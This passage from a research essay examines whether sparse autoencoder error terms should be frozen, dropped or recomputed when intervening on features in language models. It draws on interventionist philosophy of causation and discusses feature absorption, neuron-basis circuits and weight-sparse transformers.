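Step 2 is close to Woodward's condition 4, but it doesn't specify the value at which to hold the error term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a causal effect as the difference between the outcomes at two values of X in given circumstances, because that difference depends on the circumstances in a nonlinear system. Freezing the error term at its clean value measures the effect in the circumstances the prompt created. Dropping the error term from both runs isolates the feature just as well and is not fat-handed either, since the two runs then differ only in the coefficient. However, it measures the effect in circumstances the network didn't create, which can change the result a great deal, as the earlier example with a neuron in the next layer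 showed.

Step 3 is less obvious than it looks, because the code that splices an SAE into a network computes the error term from the reconstruction, and therefore from the coefficients. If that code is the causal model, the coefficients cause the error term, and recomputing the error term after an edit always cancels the edit. Alternatively, the causal model can treat the coefficients and the error term as separate quantities, both computed from the original activation.

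Both models give identical numbers on clean runs, so those runs can't show which model is right. The encyclopedia entry describes the same situation, in which two systems of equations fit all the observed data equally well but give different predictions about what would happen if someone changed one variable. The second model is preferable here because the network computes its activation before anyone applies an SAE, and the coefficients and error term both describe that activation. This reasoning supports step 3, but it also leads to the main objection.

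### Can a researcher set the coefficient and the error term separately?

If one activation determines both the coefficient and the error term, it may be impossible to change one and keep the other. In the earlier worked example, where the encoder captures three quarters of the activation's first coordinate, the first coordinate of the error term is always a third of the coefficient. Zeroing the coefficient while freezing the error term gives a coefficient of 0 and an error of 0.5 in that coordinate, a combination that no activation produces.

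Woodward calls the missing property independent fixability. A set of variables has it if interventions could set each variable to any of its possible values, whatever values the others have.

#### Decisions and brain states

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about mental causes. Suppose a decision can't change unless a brain state does, and the brain state causes an action. In *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, Baumgartner argues that on Woodward's original definitions, the decision can't also cause the action. An intervention on the decision would have to leave the brain state unchanged, because the brain state affects the action by its own route. No such intervention is possible, so the definitions imply that the decision causes nothing.

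Woodward replies in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011 draft, published 2015) that arguments of this kind hold the wrong things fixed. On Baumgartner's reading, the revised theory allows an intervention to change whatever its target depends on by definition or by this kind of necessity. Total cholesterol, the standard example, is the sum of HDL, which helps prevent heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. Nobody would test the effect of total cholesterol by trying to change it while holding both HDL and LDL fixed.

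Baumgartner accepts the example but doubts that it carries over to decisions and brain states. Total cholesterol has no causal powers beyond those of its two components, so they can't distort a test of it. Someone who believes that decisions have causal powers of their own can't assume that brain states won't distort a test of decisions. An experiment couldn't settle whether the decision contributes to the action or only the brain state does, unless someone changed the decision and left the brain state alone.

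#### How far the analogy holds

A coefficient depends on its activation much as total cholesterol depends on its components. A researcher shouldn't hold the activation fixed while changing the coefficient, because that would cancel the edit. Woodward and Baumgartner should agree on this, since nobody supposes that a coefficient affects later layers except through the vector it contributes to the activation.

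The coefficient and the error term contribute to the same sum, as HDL and LDL contribute to total cholesterol. Freezing the error term is like raising HDL while holding LDL fixed and letting the total rise. The comparison with decisions and brain states does not hold here, because the experiment that is impossible in the brain is easy in a network. Later layers receive only the total, and the researcher can replace that total with any vector.

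How to describe the result remains in doubt. The encyclopedia distinguishes "setting" a variable in an equation to a new value from interventions that must also be possible in some sense. For example, we can write an equation that links being a kitten or a lizard to being warm-blooded, and then switch the animal, even though we have no coherent idea of what it would mean to turn a lizard into a kitten. Moving the moon without disturbing anything else that affects the tides may be physically impossible, but Woodward counts it as a possible intervention because we can use gravitational theory to work out what the tides would do.

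A frozen-error edit passes this test when described as a step along the feature's direction, because the researcher can run the network and observe the result. In the worked example, the same edit fails when described as an activation with a coefficient of 0 and an error term of $(0.5, 1)$, because no such activation exists. A researcher can always report the step, but has to re-encode the edited activation and check the consistency condition before saying that the feature's coefficient changed and the SAE's error term did not.

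An edited activation can pass that check and still be unnatural. Guo and colleagues found that steering moves activations almost entirely outside the directions along which the activations of similar prompts differ. But they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, whose activations can differ along at most ten directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so nearly any edit would have looked unusual.

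#### Ambiguous edits

A separate problem is that the instruction "set total cholesterol to medium" has no single effect. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines define total cholesterol as "medium" when one of HDL and LDL is high and the other is low. In their invented numbers, the probability of heart disease is 0.1 with high HDL and 0.8 with high LDL. A randomized trial of one drug would still produce a single number, with no sign that another drug could produce the opposite result.

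"Set the coefficient to zero" is just as ambiguous if it means making the encoder return zero. In the worked example, a ReLU encoder returns zero for the activations $(0, 1)$, $(0, 5)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Freezing the error term specifies a single activation, $(0.5, 1)$, but the encoder returns 0.375 for it.

The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Spirtes and Scheines give a second version in which heart disease depends only on the total, so every way of reaching "medium" gives a probability of 0.3. A researcher could test for this in a network by making several edits that all bring the re-encoded coefficient to zero. If the output changes by about the same amount each time, the researcher can attribute the effect to the coefficient without worrying much about the choice of edit. If the results differ, the effect is best reported as a range.

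### The case for recomputing later errors

The argument for recomputing is that claims about what a feature does in a network should describe the network as it actually runs, where later error terms change in response to the edit. Freezing those terms is a second intervention, so the result no longer shows the effect of the feature edit alone.

*Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (Woodward, 2007) distinguishes total from direct causes much as Pearl distinguishes total from direct effects. To show that X is a total cause of Y, a researcher must intervene on X alone. An experiment that freezes later error terms intervenes on those terms as well as the feature, so it can't show that the feature is a total cause.

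Some claims are about only one causal route, though, and testing them requires holding the other routes fixed. Woodward's example is the birth control pill, which raises the risk of thrombosis directly but lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which is also a risk factor. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the pill would have no total effect on thrombosis, but an experiment that held pregnancy fixed would still reveal its direct effect.

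The same could happen with a feature that raises the output metric by 2 through later features and lowers it by 2 through later error terms. Ablating the feature while recomputing the error terms leaves the metric unchanged, so a researcher might discard the feature. Ablating it with the error terms frozen lowers the metric by 2.

So the reply is correct in principle, and finding the edges of a sparse feature circuit requires experiments of this kind. But an error term is a much worse variable to hold fixed than pregnancy, partly because a different SAE would divide later activations differently between features and error terms.

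The objection about separate settability is also more serious at later layers. At the edited layer, the frozen-error edit is always a step of known length along one direction, but at a later layer the encoder determines the step. In the earlier JumpReLU example, freezing the error term turned a rise to 1.05 into 2.00 and a fall to 0.95 into 0. Re-encoding exposes the mistake in the rising case, because the encoder returns 2.00 instead of 1.05. It doesn't expose the mistake in the falling case, because an activation of 0 has the intended coefficient and error term, both 0, even though the network computed 0.95.

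Recomputing the error terms gives the total effect only if attention patterns and normalization factors are also allowed to change. The argument for recomputing also doesn't apply if a researcher is deliberately making a claim about a simplified copy of the model, such as the local replacement model, which is defined with frozen error terms.

### Two hard cases

#### A general feature absorbed into a specific one

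*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a fault that no treatment of the error term can fix. Whenever the word "short" appears, the network could represent both "short" and the more general fact that the word starts with S. Using a separate feature for each would take two active features, but an SAE can use just one by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off. Training favors this solution because it uses fewer active features.

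In a toy version, the general concept is the first coordinate of the activation and the specific concept is the second. An ordinary S-word gives $(1, 0)$ and "short" gives $(1, 1)$. The SAE learns the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ and uses only one at a time. It reconstructs both activations perfectly, so the error term is zero, and freezing it gives the same result as dropping it. On "short", ablating the general feature does nothing because the feature is already off, even if the network relies on the first coordinate. Ablating the specific feature removes both concepts.

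Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma-2-2B, with the error term included in the run. One feature at layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. They asked the model for the word's first letter and measured how strongly it preferred the right one. Ablating the "short" feature changed this preference far more than ablating any other feature. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature's direction before ablating it.

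Ablating the "short" feature is a sound intervention on that SAE feature, but a fat-handed one on the concept "short", because it also deletes what the network uses to spell the word. Chanin and colleagues separated the concept from the spelling information by removing the shared component, but a researcher can only do this if they suspect the problem and already have a direction for the general concept. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

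Absorption at a later layer can make a circuit misleading even if the output is right. Suppose an upstream edit adds a specific concept to an activation that already contains the general concept "starts with S". In the later SAE, the general feature then turns off and the specific one turns on. A graph would show the upstream feature suppressing "starts with S", although the amount of that concept in the activation hasn't changed.

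#### An intermediate result in the error term

The earlier experiments on Gemma-2-2B suggested that error terms may contain partial results that the model uses to build a later feature. Suppose an upstream feature causes a middle layer to compute a result of 1.0. The middle layer's SAE captures 0.2 of it in a feature and leaves 0.8 in the error term. A later feature is active if the sum of these two parts exceeds 0.5.

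| Edit | Middle error term | Total | Later feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 | On |
| Zero the middle feature | 0.8, frozen | 0.8 | On |
| Zero the upstream feature | 0, recomputed | 0 | Off |
| Zero the upstream feature | 0.8, frozen | 0.8 | On |

Two of these edits leave the same total of 0.8 but support different conclusions. Zeroing the middle feature correctly shows that the later feature doesn't need it. Zeroing the upstream feature with the middle error term frozen wrongly suggests that the later feature doesn't need the upstream one either, because the frozen error term still supplies a result that only the upstream feature could have produced.

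Four fifths of the information that the middle feature represents was in the error term all along, so even the correct result at the middle layer doesn't show that the later feature doesn't depend on that information.

### Circuits without SAE errors

Some researchers avoid the error term by working with MLP neurons instead of an SAE. An MLP computes one value per neuron, then multiplies the vector of these values by a matrix to get its output. The neurons therefore account for the whole output, apart from any fixed bias, and there is no error term. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite absorption and uninterpretable error terms in SAEs as reasons to work with neurons.

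They also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the matrix had mixed the neurons. On verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than those built from the output coordinates. With a better method of scoring neurons, about 200 of them gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which made neuron circuits about as small as SAE circuits. The SAE circuits in this comparison could include error nodes.

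Using neurons lets a researcher change one value in the edited layer without changing any others, and there is no encoder that might compute different values from the edited activations. But a neuron may not stand for one concept, so isolating it may not isolate anything a person would name. Anyone testing a circuit must also decide what to do with the thousands of neurons outside it. Arora and colleagues set them to their average values.

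The scoring method also uses freezing, holding attention patterns, normalization factors and part of each neuron's activation function constant when it computes gradients. The activation function is $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, and the method freezes $\sigma(x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. At $x = 1$, the neuron's value is 0.73. If an edit lowers $x$ to −1, the true value is −0.27, but with $\sigma(x)$ frozen it is −0.73. Arora and colleagues therefore use the frozen version only to choose neurons, and test the resulting circuits in the original model.

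A more drastic option is to train a network that is easier to analyze. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues force most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The circuits for 20 simple Python tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. A researcher can inspect all of these connections, and there is no unexplained vector to keep or discard.

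This approach, however, explains a different network. Gao and colleagues have to train these sparse models from scratch, which is extremely inefficient, and they expect the models will probably never match the most capable ones. They also had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To explain an existing network, they train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every attention and MLP block. Each bridge encodes the ordinary network's activation into a few nonzero values and decodes them again, which, as Gao and colleagues note, makes it a kind of sparse autoencoder. Whatever the bridge fails to reconstruct is an error term, so a researcher who edits the ordinary network through a bridge must again decide whether to freeze it.
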